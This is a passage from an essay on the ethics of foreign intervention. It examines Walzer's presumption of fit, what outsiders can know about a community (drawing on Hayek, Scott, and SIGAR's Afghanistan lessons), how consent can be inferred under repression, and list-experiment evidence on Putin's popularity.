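The Iranian revolution against the Shah came as "a sudden upsurge of previously invisible political currents", and Walzer concludes that foreigners can never point to a tyranny and say that self-determination has clearly failed. But the same surprise counts against the presumption of fit, since a foreigner who presumed in the mid-1970s that the Shah's government fitted the Iranian people would have been badly wrong. The Iranian case supports patience, because people may be about to act for themselves, but a foreigner can be patient without presuming anything in the ruler's favour.

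### A rule for the ignorant or a form of respect

Walzer's presumption might be a rule for outsiders who know too little about a community, or a way of respecting the community however much they know about it. His writing supports both readings, which have different consequences for an outsider who learns more.

The first reading takes Walzer's account of foreigners literally. He says that they must presume fit because they lack the history and experience to judge. His phrase "in the first instance" suggests that they might judge later. The phrase "radically apparent" concerns what an observer can see, and he also says that foreigners cannot judge the relative strength of a democratic or feminist movement in another country. On this reading, the presumption is a sensible precaution that foreigners no longer need once they know enough about the community, much as a gardener who takes over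 an unfamiliar garden in winter should dig nothing up until he has seen what grows there.

Yet directly after introducing the presumption, Walzer writes that it "is simply the respect that foreigners owe to a historic community". Several later passages make little sense if foreigners' ignorance is the only problem. He says foreigners may not join a civil war even if they believe one party would win a free election under ideal conditions, because they have no right to make their own beliefs "definitive for other people". He says no foreigner can rightly override popular support for a government even if that support is ignorant, which allows that the foreigner may know more than the supporters. He also argues that rights distribute the authority to make decisions, so anyone who proposes to enforce rights in another country must explain why he should be the one to decide. Knowing more would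 not be enough, just as the friends' good judgement did not entitle them to file for the divorce.

The two readings give different answers when the evidence is good but nothing terrible is happening. For example, foreigners might have reliable evidence that four in five people in a country reject its government, although those people have neither rebelled nor asked for help. If the presumption is a rule for the ignorant, this evidence defeats it, and any remaining objection must rest on the likely resistance or some other harm. If the presumption expresses respect, the foreigners should still wait, because the people are free not to rebel. Walzer's exceptions support waiting, since they do not include widespread but quiet discontent. His remarks on invitations also support the second reading. A majority that openly asks for help gives permission as well as evidence of its views, the two roles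 of consent that Parry distinguished.

Walzer comes closest to addressing the question when he discusses civil war. He is "inclined to doubt" that the issues are, "in any simple sense, empirical issues", meaning that an intervener's mistake may not be a mistake of fact. Some people favour intervention because they think self-determination is too slow or too costly, or because they dislike its probable result. Walzer calls these "principled denials of self-determination", and more information about the country would not refute them. He also says that nobody can resolve the issues empirically in any case, because there are no reliable measures of popular feeling during a civil war. Better measures would answer this second claim.

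Walzer may have intended both readings, so that foreigners must presume something because they are ignorant, and should presume fit out of respect. This is a natural way to understand his opening pages, but it leaves open what happens once a foreigner is no longer ignorant. Respect for the fit between a government and its people should end when the foreigner discovers that there is none, but respect for the people's own way of dealing with their government should continue, because people who reject their government still have to decide what to do about it. From the discussion of Nicaragua onwards, Walzer mostly defends the people's own political process, including its slowness and compromises, and he ends by describing his whole argument as a defence of politics. The respect reading therefore fits the essay as a whole better, although the ignorance reading fits the sentences in which he introduces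 the presumption.

### Two kinds of universalism

Walzer makes the case for respect more openly in his Oxford lectures, where he contrasts two ways of holding that some moral truths apply to everyone. The first, which he calls covering-law universalism, holds that there is one law, one justice and one correct account of the good society for all. A nation that believes it has this law is likely to feel a duty to bring it to others, and Walzer's example is Rudyard Kipling's verses about the English clearing other lands of evil. The second, reiterative universalism, holds that every people has the same right to work out a way of life, and that the results will differ. He finds it in the Book of Amos, where God tells the Israelites that he also brought the Philistines and the Syrians out of other lands. Each people has its own liberation, and there is no reason to expect their laws to be the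 same.

Walzer imagines a hundred architects from different times and places, each designing a home, a temple or a school, to explain how different results could all be right. They all want to get the building right, but none of them is trying to design the single perfect building that would make the others' work unnecessary. Critics can still find faults in every design, and because all the buildings are for human beings, they will share some features.

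A person impressed by so much variety might favour non-intervention merely by default, because other peoples' histories seem to have nothing to do with his own. Walzer thinks there is also "a positive foundation", which he describes as tolerance and mutual respect. He says he must defend self-determination even if he believes that people will often choose badly, though he might oppose it where their choices are virtually sure to violate critically important moral principles. Someone who can tell that another people is choosing badly is not too ignorant to judge, so if he should still hold back, it must be for a reason other than ignorance.

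In the lectures, Walzer still uses outsiders' ignorance as a warning against confidence. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre bravely supported the Algerian revolt against France in the 1950s, but according to Walzer he firmly believed that its leaders shared the principles of the French left and would build a just society on them. Walzer calls this a radically false view of the Algerian movement. People who expect each liberation to turn out differently cannot predict the results either, he says, but they "at least expect to be surprised". Sartre's error would be a poor argument for having opposed Algerian independence, since Walzer thinks a people's right to liberation does not depend on its holding the correct ideology.

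Walzer makes a related point about empire, where the outsider's error is a mistaken belief about the people he rules. He would not call Mill's work for the East India Company vile, but he thinks even benevolent colonial rule depends on a dangerous belief that the subject people can no longer shape their own lives. He says Indians showed that the belief was false when they rebelled in 1857.

The political theorist Peter Sutch (2009), in *International justice and the reform of global governance*, argues that these ideas gave Walzer the vocabulary he had lacked in early exchanges with his critics, and that he gradually relaxed the principle of non-intervention over his career. Walzer's (2006) talk on regime change, in *Arguing About War*, shows some of this shift. He now supported limited force, such as no-fly zones, against brutal regimes that had committed aggression or massacre and might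 do so again, and he was willing to design it so that it might also help bring them down. But he still denied that replacing a regime could by itself justify a war. He thought that ending the "normal brutality" of governments had to be left to a revolution by the people who lived under them, as in France and in the England of Charles I.

His later arguments against going further had less to do with ignorance than with the harm war could do. In 2006 he stressed that war has unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. When Kupfer (2026), in *On War*, asked him whether peace in the Middle East would require regime change in Iran, he expressed doubts about preventive war and recalled that it had been smart to wait out the Cold War.

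In the 2006 talk, Walzer also allows outsiders to override local tradition after a just war. An army that stops a massacre will probably have to replace the government responsible, and he thinks it should then open the way to democracy. He could imagine compromises with local religious authorities, but not on legal equality for women. The American occupiers of Japan wrote that equality into the constitution, and sixty years later Japanese conservatives were campaigning to repeal it in the name of traditional values. Walzer thought the possibility of repeal helped to vindicate the Americans, because the Japanese were free to debate the matter and settle it by majority. A democratic constitution lets people undo an outsider's mistakes, even if it was imposed without their consent.

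Walzer opposed the 2011 intervention in Libya without suggesting that outsiders had misunderstood the country. In *The Case Against Our Attack on Libya*, he expected a cruel repression if Muammar Qaddafi defeated the rebels. He objected that the attack had no clear aim and too little Arab support, but said that neither would matter if its purpose were to stop a massacre, as it would have been in Rwanda or Darfur. He wrote that overthrowing a tyrant "has to be local work" and that, sadly, the locals could not do it in this case. He thought foreigners should help the rebels and dissidents escape and make sure they had somewhere to go.

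## What do members of a community know that outsiders do not?

Walzer writes that foreigners have not learned a country's history or felt its people's loyalties. Mill writes that a foreign official in India lacks what a native knows almost by instinct. The difference matters to the case against intervention because a foreigner can learn history from books but cannot acquire instinctive knowledge that way.

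Critics of intervention say outsiders lack four kinds of knowledge: particular facts, such as who owes loyalty to whom; how to get things done; what a practice means to the people who live by it; and what a people wants on questions it has not yet settled.

### Who owes loyalty to whom

After the Taliban fell in 2001, American officials in Afghanistan had to decide which local leaders to work with. They often chose badly, according to *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a report by SIGAR, the office that the US Congress created to oversee the twenty-year, $145 billion reconstruction of Afghanistan. The report draws on thirteen years of audits and other oversight work, thousands of government documents, and more than 760 interviews with officials, officers, development experts and others.

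They found that the Americans had misunderstood the patronage networks that grew up during decades of war. The Americans made the heads of these networks more powerful by bringing them into new government institutions. They also treated corruption as the crimes of individual officials, when it was part of how the system worked. Security contractors whom the US paid to protect its convoys and building sites gave a substantial part of the money to insurgents in return for not being attacked.

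Afghans could have written these facts down for Americans to read, so outsiders can acquire this kind of knowledge through study, but there is a great deal of it. A district with 200 influential people contains 19,900 pairs who might be allies, debtors or enemies, and one marriage or killing can change many of these relationships. An adviser to General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of the foreign forces, said the campaign required "a level of local knowledge that I don't have about my own hometown".

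Like Mill's officials, outsiders must also rely on informants who have interests of their own. One American told SIGAR that Afghans "played" his team all the time. The political scientist Timothy Longman saw something similar in Rwanda, where he ran a human rights office after the genocide. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 5* (2016), by King, Bush and colleagues, he recalls that most foreign aid workers knew very little Rwandan history, and that many foreigners accepted the new government's account of it, which left out the ruling party's crimes. They had learned this account from the Rwandans who had the most to gain from it.

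### How things get done

Some facts are useful only to a person who is there when they are true. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used this point against central economic planning. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of logic if a single mind knew every resource and everything people wanted, but that this information exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of separate people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is for sale this week. Hayek called this "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and he thought that practically everyone has some that others lack.

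Hayek gave two reasons why these people cannot simply send what they know to a central office. Circumstances keep changing, so the steamer may have sailed before the office replies. The office would also have to work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That man knows little about the rest of the world, but he can learn much of what he needs from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and people far away use less tin without knowing why.

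Hayek's planner could be a native of the country, so the argument counts against a ministry in the capital as well as a foreign one. It also gives borders no special importance, since a foreign shipper who has worked in a port for years may know it better than the minister. Hayek allowed that others can use local knowledge with the "active coöperation" of the person who has it. This is a reason for outsiders to work with local people, but not clearly a reason to stay away.

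Politics also has no equivalent of the price of tin. Farmers in the north cannot look at a single number to learn how much a land law would hurt people in the south. The man on the spot may therefore be badly informed about the effects of a national policy, even if he knows exactly what it would do to his village.

The political scientist James C. Scott made a related criticism of governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that officials simplify a society so that they can tax or reform it, for example by giving everyone a fixed surname and recording who owns each field. He called a society that officials can read "legible". One of his main examples is scientific forestry in Germany, where foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species because these were easier to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but the next did much worse because the foresters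 had cleared away much of what kept the soil fertile.

Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill that such schemes ignore. A ship's captain who has crossed the ocean hands over to a local pilot at the harbour, because the pilot knows its currents and traffic. Some of the pilot's skill is tacit knowledge, which he shows in practice but cannot fully put into words. Scott also described how Parisian taxi drivers protest by obeying every traffic rule, which brings the city to a halt. Traffic normally moves because drivers know which rules to ignore and when, which a foreigner would not know from memorising the whole code.

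A foreigner can acquire such skill by taking part, but not by reading. In *An Ethnographic Approach*, the political scientist Séverine Autesserre (2014) explains that she had to take part herself to study the habits of foreign peacebuilders. People take their habits so much for granted, she writes, that asking about them is like asking fish to describe water. A foreigner could learn how an Afghan district runs in the same way, but it would take years and might teach him little about the next district. The people who decide on an intervention have rarely had such training.

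Most of Scott's planners were not foreigners. In the 1970s, for instance, Tanzania's own government moved millions of people into planned villages. Scott also thought that ignorance alone was not enough to cause a disaster. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on the book, quotes his list of the conditions: a legible society makes large-scale social engineering possible, an ideology of scientific progress makes officials want it, an authoritarian state has the determination to carry it out, and a weak civil society cannot resist. Planners who know just as little therefore do less harm when people can refuse.

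### What a practice means to the people who live by it

In *Can Might Make Rights?*, John Sianghio (2022) recalls that as a researcher attached to an American combat unit in Afghanistan, he smiled and waved at children in dozens of villages to put people at ease. In one village, two girls of about ten waved back, and a man took them behind a gate and beat them. Sianghio walked towards the man, ready to stop him at gunpoint, until his team leader intervened. Sianghio blamed himself for not understanding what the wave would mean there, though he also thought he could not have known how that village would react.

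Some philosophers think that such misunderstandings involve more than missing facts. Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), used the example of voting. An observer can see people marking slips of paper and putting them in a box, but the people are voting only if they distinguish a free choice from a forced one and understand the result as a decision. These ideas are part of the practice, not just opinions that each voter holds about it, so a survey of opinions could miss them.

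Taylor contrasted societies in which people bargain as separate parties with the traditional Japanese village, where people placed great value on unanimous decisions. If one party had outvoted another there, the villagers would have thought that their consensus had broken down. If a foreigner held a ballot in such a village and 60 per cent voted for a new headman, he might think he had learned what the village wanted, while the villagers thought he had divided it. A second ballot with a higher turnout would not correct his mistake. He would have to learn what the villagers count as agreeing, which they could explain only through other ideas of theirs that he might also misunderstand.

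The main reply is that an outsider can understand people's account of a practice without accepting it. Members can be wrong about what they are doing. They may call a decision unanimous when the poorest families were afraid to object, and a foreigner might notice this sooner than the headman. In his later essay *Understanding and Ethnocentricity*, Taylor himself denied that people's descriptions of their own practices are beyond correction. He thought outsiders should look for a language for comparing both ways of life, which may also show them errors in their own.

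Sianghio adds that societies have always formed their values partly through contact with others. If so, a foreigner trying to understand a custom does not have to start from nothing, and the people he asks may already be used to explaining themselves to strangers.

Outsiders can therefore gain much of this knowledge through study, if they learn the language and talk to people at length. In Afghanistan, foreign advisers drafted new business laws with little Afghan involvement. Clerics and members of parliament objected that parts of the laws conflicted with Islamic law. SIGAR found that the advisers knew too little about Islamic law to respond effectively, but they could have learned a good deal more about it.

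Outsiders can learn facts about a community more easily than they can come to share its feelings. A foreigner may know that a burial ground is sacred and still list it as one of ten drawbacks of a new road, because he has no sense of how much it matters. He can learn that the villagers would rather lose their houses, and this may be enough for him to judge the road correctly, but he won't grieve for the burial ground as they would. If he then builds the road anyway, it is because he doesn't care enough, and more information might not help.

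### What a people has not settled

Afghans had been fighting over the position of women for more than a century before the Americans arrived. SIGAR traces attempts at reform to the late nineteenth century and notes that they often met violent resistance, especially in the countryside. An American who asked in 2002 what Afghans wanted for women could have learned what many individual Afghans wanted, but could not have found a national decision, because there was none. Walzer's Nicaraguan rebels were in a similar position in 1978, before they made their bargain with the rest of the opposition.

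Even complete knowledge of everyone's opinions may not reveal what a people wants. Suppose three groups of equal size are choosing a constitution. The first would like a monarchy most, then a republic, then a federation. The second would like a republic most, then a federation, then a monarchy. The third would like a federation most, then a monarchy, then a republic. Two thirds of the people then prefer a monarchy to a republic, two thirds a republic to a federation, and two thirds a federation to a monarchy. Whichever constitution they adopt, a majority would have preferred one of the others. The result will depend on the order in which they vote, or on who persuades whom.

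The members of the three groups do not know the answer either. Parents who have not yet named their baby know no more about its name than the neighbours do, but the choice is still theirs, even if a neighbour guesses the name correctly. Until a people has decided, there is no decision for an outsider to discover by study, and he is not ignorant of anything that its members know. If he should leave the decision to them, the reason is a matter of values rather than knowledge.

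An outsider may also change a community's decision by trying to help. In *For Epistemological and Prudent Internationalism*, the Indian legal scholar B.S. Chimni (2012) warns that hasty outside action often undermines local movements for democracy and human rights, because their opponents can accuse them of working with foreigners who want to destabilise the country. A foreigner might be right that a reform would win in five years without outside help, but cause it to fail by supporting it.

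### Evidence from Afghanistan and Congo

Americans could have avoided some of their mistakes in Afghanistan without inside knowledge. SIGAR describes schools designed with roofs too heavy to install without cranes, in mountains where cranes could not operate. Designers switched to lighter roofs, which could not support the snow. American law also required the schools to have wheelchair ramps and extra-wide doors, even where the land was too rugged for wheelchairs. Planners put some buildings on steep slopes or in riverbeds that they could have found on a map.

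From 2003 to 2015, the United States spent more than $1 billion on legal programmes in Afghanistan, about 90 per cent of it on a formal legal system. Yet Afghans took an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of their civil disputes to informal bodies in their own communities. After foreign and Afghan troops cleared the Taliban from Marjah, in Helmand province, in 2010, the formal judges there heard only five cases in the first year. An Afghan who oversaw the staffing of local governments told SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, that people had never seen such a system and wanted to know whether it worked. The Taliban offered quicker judgments under rules that people already understood.

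But by 2007 international legal experts were already pointing out that the Americans and their allies had neglected informal justice. In 2009 the US State Department called traditional dispute resolution a "pillar" of the effort, but it still received only a small share of the money. Barnett Rubin, a former State Department adviser, told SIGAR that competing with the Taliban's courts would have meant allowing Islamic law, which was politically impossible for the United States. SIGAR concluded that many mistakes came from "willful disregard" of information that may have been available. Some officials wanted to replace Afghan institutions, so they saw little reason to study them.

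Autesserre wanted to know why capable and well-meaning foreigners stay ignorant. She had worked for aid organisations in several countries before becoming a researcher. For her book *Peaceland* (2014), she spent fifteen months in the field and conducted hundreds of interviews, according to a review in Times Higher Education. She worked mostly in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with shorter visits to Burundi, Cyprus, Israel and the Palestinian territories, South Sudan and Timor-Leste. The diplomats, peacekeepers and aid workers she studied often had the host government's permission, so much of what they did was not intervention in McMahan's sense, but they needed the same knowledge that an intervener would need.

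In a 2014 Carnegie Council talk about her book *Peaceland*, Séverine Autesserre said that only a few of the foreign peacebuilders she met had known anything about the country before they arrived. Their employers had hired them for technical skills and experience of other conflicts. Many spoke no local language, and colleagues distrusted those who stayed a long time, believing they had "gone native". *Constructing Knowledge of the Host Country* (2014) describes Michel Losembe, a Congolese businessman who was tired of foreigners talking down to him. When he introduced himself at one meeting as a Puerto Rican, they listened to him with much more respect.

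Because these foreigners knew little about Congo, they relied on a simple story in which illegal mining caused the war, rape was its main consequence, and a stronger state was the solution. Autesserre argues that their focus on rape made it a more useful bargaining tool for armed groups, and that their efforts to strengthen the state helped the army abuse more people.

Susanna Campbell, a reviewer in the roundtable by King and colleagues, objects that most of Autesserre's data concern what foreigners do, not how this affects peace. Autesserre counts a project as successful if most of the people involved think it promoted peace, but such opinions can change between the middle and the end of a project. Campbell also points out that many organisations already follow the recommended methods for learning about local conditions and still fail.

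In *Why Do Peacebuilding Interventions Often Fail?*, a 2014 Duck of Minerva interview, Autesserre mentions better evidence. Anne Holohan, Adam Moore and others showed that the same international programme can do much better or worse depending on whether its staff socialise with their local counterparts. These comparisons hold the programme constant, but foreigners who make local friends gain trust and cooperation as well as knowledge, so it remains unclear how much the knowledge helped.

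Neither Autesserre nor SIGAR can show how much of the failure was due to ignorance. SIGAR's other lessons concern incoherent strategy, unrealistic deadlines, unsustainable projects, unsuitable staff, constant violence and poor evaluation. The violence also caused some of the ignorance, because it kept officials from visiting the places they were trying to help. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Humanitarian non-intervention*, lists ignorance as one of three structural causes of failed military interventions. The others are that interveners pursue conflicting aims and that democratic politicians choose what they can persuade voters to support. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare well-informed and badly informed interveners who had similar aims and resources.

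The evidence supports a more limited claim, that outsiders with plenty of money and twenty years to learn can remain badly informed. It also shows that local people may object for reasons other than the outsiders' mistakes. Autesserre's interviewees told her that they rejected "the very act of imposition", whether or not they liked what the foreigners were offering. They made the same complaint about elections and foreign toilet designs, and would have objected to an imposed design even if the foreigners had known exactly what suited the village.

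Autesserre thinks outside support is often necessary and that technical expertise has made it more effective. She recommends hiring more country specialists and putting local staff in charge of designing projects. Mill also wanted specialists, but he would not have given Indians that much control.

### Which members know?

Jabar Naimee, who governed four Afghan provinces at different times, told SIGAR that in most districts "we never even heard the real problems of the people", and that officials had assumed that military operations and government staff would bring stability. Naimee was Afghan himself, but a governor sent from the capital may share a villager's nationality and religion and still know little about who controls the village's water.

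Differences of class, sex, region and sect all limit what members know about one another. Landlords may not know which tenants are in debt to a moneylender. Village women may tell a foreign midwife things they would never tell a male official from their own country. A businessman in Kinshasa lives about 1,500 kilometres from the fighting in eastern Congo. An official from one sect may have learned about another sect's festivals from the same books as a foreigner. The foreigners who ignored Losembe were wrong, but they would also have been wrong to assume that he spoke for all Congolese.

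Sometimes a foreigner knows more than a member. Longman had lived in Rwanda before 1994 and spoke the language. Many leaders of the party that took power that year had grown up as refugees in Uganda, and he may well have known parts of Rwandan life better than some of them did. Chimni is wary of relying on emigrants for a similar reason. He says their understanding of their country is often "frozen in time", and they do not face the consequences of what they recommend. He wants outsiders to consult a wide range of local people instead. This is sensible, but an outsider needs to know a country fairly well to tell whether the range is wide enough.

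Members usually have some advantage over foreigners. They speak the same language, learned much of the same history at school, and can often tell what will offend their compatriots. This helps them predict how people will react to a foreign army or an insult to the national religion. It helps much less with a dispute over grazing land at the other end of the country. The herders and farmers involved are the experts on that, and both the foreign adviser and the minister in the capital need to ask them.

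The ignorance argument therefore counts against many national governments too, as Mill's did in *On Liberty*. A defender could reply that a country's people understand it together, though none of them understands all of it. But they can combine what they know only if they can talk, organise and bargain with one another. A dictator who punishes people for speaking openly keeps them ignorant of each other, and foreigners ignorant of them.

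## Can outsiders find out what a people consents to?

A foreign government considering intervention in a dictatorship can rarely ask the people there what they want. It has to infer their wishes from what they say in public, what exiles say on their behalf, or surveys that may miss many of them. How reliable the inference must be depends on why their consent matters.

### Evidence and permission

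An intervener may want a people's consent as evidence that the intervention would help them, or as permission to go ahead. Parry (2025) adds in *Intervention and Consent* that consent has a practical benefit, since people who welcome foreign troops are less likely to resist them. He quotes a British peacekeeping manual that treats consent as necessary for any prospect of success. Permission can depend on who offers help. Vicky, who refused Robert's help against her attacker, might be a pacifist or want to settle the matter herself, but she might also object to Robert in particular because of their troubled history.

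A people that would accept help from a neighbour might refuse it from the country that used to rule it. A foreigner who learns that a people wants to be rescued therefore still does not know whether it would accept rescue from his own country.

A government that treats consent only as evidence can interview a few hundred well-placed people, compare their answers with other sources, and overrule them if it has better information. If it wants the people's permission, it needs to know what the people have decided, and no expert can decide for them.

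### What repression does to the answer

Parry divides the difficulty of obtaining consent into two problems. One, the communication problem, is that people living under repression usually have no way to tell outsiders what they want. A regime that is killing its citizens will not hold a referendum on foreign intervention, and a massacre may be over before anyone else could organise one. Many victims are young children, or too desperate to make themselves heard. If intervention always required explicit consent, a dictator could make any intervention against him wrong by silencing his victims.

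The validity problem is that a people's answer may not count even if outsiders learn it. Censorship may keep people from knowing how many citizens the government has killed, or what foreign help could achieve. The regime may threaten those who welcome intervention, and rebels may threaten those who oppose it. Parry also imagines North Koreans who overwhelmingly refuse help because they believe the Kim family has a divine right to rule. It seems disrespectful to tell oppressed people that they are not competent to decide about their own lives, but it may be worse to abandon them because of beliefs their oppressors taught them.

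Better technology can ease the communication problem. The validity problem is harder, because outsiders have to judge which of a people's beliefs are really their own, and according to the ignorance argument, outsiders are bad at such judgements. An intervener who wants to go ahead can also dismiss any refusal as the product of propaganda.

Threats distort some answers more than others. Suppose half the people in a country privately want foreign help, and fear of the regime makes 80 per cent of them say publicly that they don't. The other half sincerely oppose it. Nine in ten people will then refuse help in public, but only five of those nine will mean it. The remaining one in ten, who ask for help openly, almost certainly mean it, unless armed rebels are making threats as well. Public refusals are therefore weak evidence in a dictatorship. Requests for help are stronger evidence, though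 only about the few people who dare to make them.

### Substitutes for asking

Outsiders could consult proxies, people whose views stand in for those of the whole population. Parry mentions a representative sample, the diaspora, and people elsewhere who have lived through similar abuses and a similar intervention. People still in the country share the population's situation, but they also share its fear and its censored news. Exiles can speak freely, but many left because they disagreed with their compatriots, and they will not face the bombing themselves. Liberians who lived through a UN peacekeeping mission can describe what it was like, but they cannot say whether Syrians would accept one.

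Another proposal is to treat a people as consenting unless they explicitly and validly refuse, as doctors do with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Parry finds this most plausible when the abuses are extreme, the intervention carries little risk for the population, and it stops once the abuses have stopped. A long occupation that rebuilds the country's institutions might need explicit consent. But doctors know that nearly all patients want a transfusion that will save them, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how peoples in general feel about military intervention on their behalf.

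The doctors' position changes if the patient has a tattoo refusing transfusions. Massimo Renzo, in *Revolution and Intervention*, argues that a people's past decisions can bind interveners in a similar way. A people might have signed a treaty that authorised one state to intervene but not another, or allowed no-fly zones but not air raids. His real-world example is the 1960 treaty in which Cyprus authorised Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom to intervene if necessary to restore the settlement it guaranteed. One objection is that the people who made such a decision may be dead. Renzo replies that old peace treaties and constitutions are generally thought to bind later generations. But the states that a treaty empowers are left to interpret it. Turkey cited the 1960 treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and few Greek Cypriots thought they had agreed to an invasion.

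Where there is no past decision to follow, Renzo turns to hypothetical consent, meaning what a people would agree to if they could be asked under suitable conditions. He wants outsiders to work this out from the values the people actually have, not the values they ought to have. Hypothetical consent shows only that an intervention is compatible with what the people care about, and Renzo doesn't claim that it gives permission as actual consent would. A prediction of the people's answer would have the same limit, even if an AI made it.

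Renzo treats separately the case in which a people has decided but cannot communicate its decision. If they have asked for help, staying away goes against their decision just as invading would if they had refused, even though staying away may look more respectful. The outsider should therefore act on the best evidence of what they decided, allowing for his own bias. Renzo suggests using surveys such as *People on War*, for which the International Committee of the Red Cross questioned people in twelve war-torn countries about intervention and other topics.

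These substitutes require much of the knowledge that Mill and Walzer thought foreigners lacked. To predict a people's answer, an outsider has to know their values and political traditions. Renzo thinks a refusal matters only if it rests on acceptable reasons, such as pacifism or a fear of losing valuable customs, and not on indifference or a wish to profit from the injustice. An outsider would therefore have to learn why people object as well as how many do.

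The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose proposal Parry discusses, would let outsiders intervene to find out what people consent to. They might impose a ceasefire, separate the two sides, and ask people what they want once it is safe to answer. Anything further would need explicit consent. The proposal takes the outsiders' ignorance seriously, but it permits the riskiest step before anyone has agreed to it. Parry worries that by the time outsiders have done enough for people to answer freely, there may be nothing left that needs their consent.

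### How much consent is enough

Even an outsider who knew what every person wanted would need a rule for combining their wishes. The rule might count all citizens, only the victims, or everyone the intervention would affect, including people in neighbouring countries. Renzo excludes those who are responsible for the abuses or could easily have helped to prevent them. Otherwise a majority could forbid the rescue of a minority it was persecuting.

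The wishes of the majority of victims may not determine whether intervention is permissible either. In one of Parry's cases, a kidnapper is torturing five members of a religious group, and Rachel can save them by shooting him. Four refuse because they are committed to nonviolence, and one wants to be saved. Most people think Rachel may shoot. Some philosophers conclude that one victim's consent is enough. But somebody wants to be rescued in any real crisis, so on this view a lack of consent would hardly ever rule out intervention.

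Parry proposes letting each person's answer change the weight of the benefits and harms. Suppose rescue is worth 10 units to each of the five, and Rachel's only weapon is a grenade that imposes an expected harm of 15 units on a bystander. If all five want to be saved, the benefit is 50 and she may throw it. If four refuse, she can no longer use their benefit to justify harming the bystander, and the remaining 10 units are too few. If the bystander accepts the risk, the expected harm counts for less, and Rachel may be justified again. An outsider who applied this rule to a country would need to know each group's opinion and how much it stood to gain or lose, and he could not learn from a survey whether the rule was right.

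### People who mislead one another

The members of a society may not know what it wants either, because they hide their opinions from each other as well as from foreigners. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, publicly professing a political preference different from the one held privately. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran used it to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

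In Kuran's model, each person chooses which side to support in public. Supporting a side brings rewards that grow with the number of people already on it, but a person who supports the side he privately dislikes loses integrity. He ignores his own influence on the outcome because it is tiny. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how far he privately favours the opposition, and let S be the share of people who publicly support it. On the simplest assumptions, joining the opposition is worth S + x to him, while staying with the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). He therefore joins once S reaches 1 − x, which is his threshold. Someone who strongly dislikes the government, with x at 0.8, will publicly support it until 20 per cent of the population has come out against it.

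Suppose a society has ten people, whose thresholds for joining a protest are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests whatever the others do, but he is only 10 per cent of the society, so nobody joins him. Then an official insults the second person, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent. She joins him, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third person. That makes 30 per cent and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

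If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same insult would have produced only two protesters. To predict the revolution, an outsider would have to know several people's thresholds almost exactly, and the people themselves do not know one another's. In *Now out of Never* (1991), on the fall of eastern Europe's communist governments, Kuran wrote that people who hid their dislike of these governments had misled "everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed.

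The formula also gives the ten people's private preferences. At first, five prefer the opposition, four prefer the government, and one is undecided. One person protests before the insult and nine protest after it, although only one person has changed her mind. Three of the nine protesters would still rather keep the government. Kuran reports that many of the Shah's supporters likewise went over to Khomeini as his victory became more likely. A large revolt is therefore weaker evidence of what a people wants than Walzer's exception for national revolts suggests, though Walzer himself thought that civil war hides opinion.

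The model is hard to test because nobody can observe thresholds directly, and it reduces politics to a single choice between two sides. But it shows that local revolutionaries may also be guessing what the people consent to. Renzo argues that the small groups who start revolutions, such as the Bolsheviks in Russia, cannot claim to act for the whole people. He thinks they need the people's consent, or good grounds for presuming it, just as a foreign army does.

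### Counting hidden opinions in Russia

A list experiment is a survey that lets people express a dangerous opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used one in January 2015 to find out whether Russians who told pollsters that they supported Vladimir Putin were telling the truth. They divided about 1,600 people at random into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians and said how many of them they supported, but not which. The other group did the same with Putin's name added to the list. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average, and the second 1.92. Because the groups were random, the difference of 0.81 implied that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent who said so when asked directly. From this and similar experiments, the researchers concluded that Putin's ratings were largely genuine.

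The method doesn't always hide people's answers, because someone who supports none of the names, or all of them, reveals her view of each. A more serious problem appeared when the researchers repeated the experiments. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, report that in 2020 and 2021 support for Putin was 9 to 23 percentage points lower in the list experiments than when people were asked directly. The difference looked like a result of fear, since the Russian state had become more repressive. But the researchers had also run the experiment on figures whom Russians had little reason to lie about, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

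| Figure | Date | Support, asked directly | Support, from lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% |

The list method reduced Brezhnev's measured support by as much as Putin's in the same month. The researchers think the most likely cause is artificial deflation, in which people undercount the items on a list, and do so more as the list gets longer. They also used lists to measure support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom the authorities had just arrested. If people were afraid to admit supporting him, the lists should have shown more support than direct questions did. In March 2021 the lists put his support at 23 per cent, almost the same as the 22 per cent who admitted it directly.

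Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification. They write that they might have made very strong and very wrong claims without the tests on Castro and Brezhnev. A foreign government that saw only the lists for early 2021 could have concluded that most Russians secretly opposed their president.

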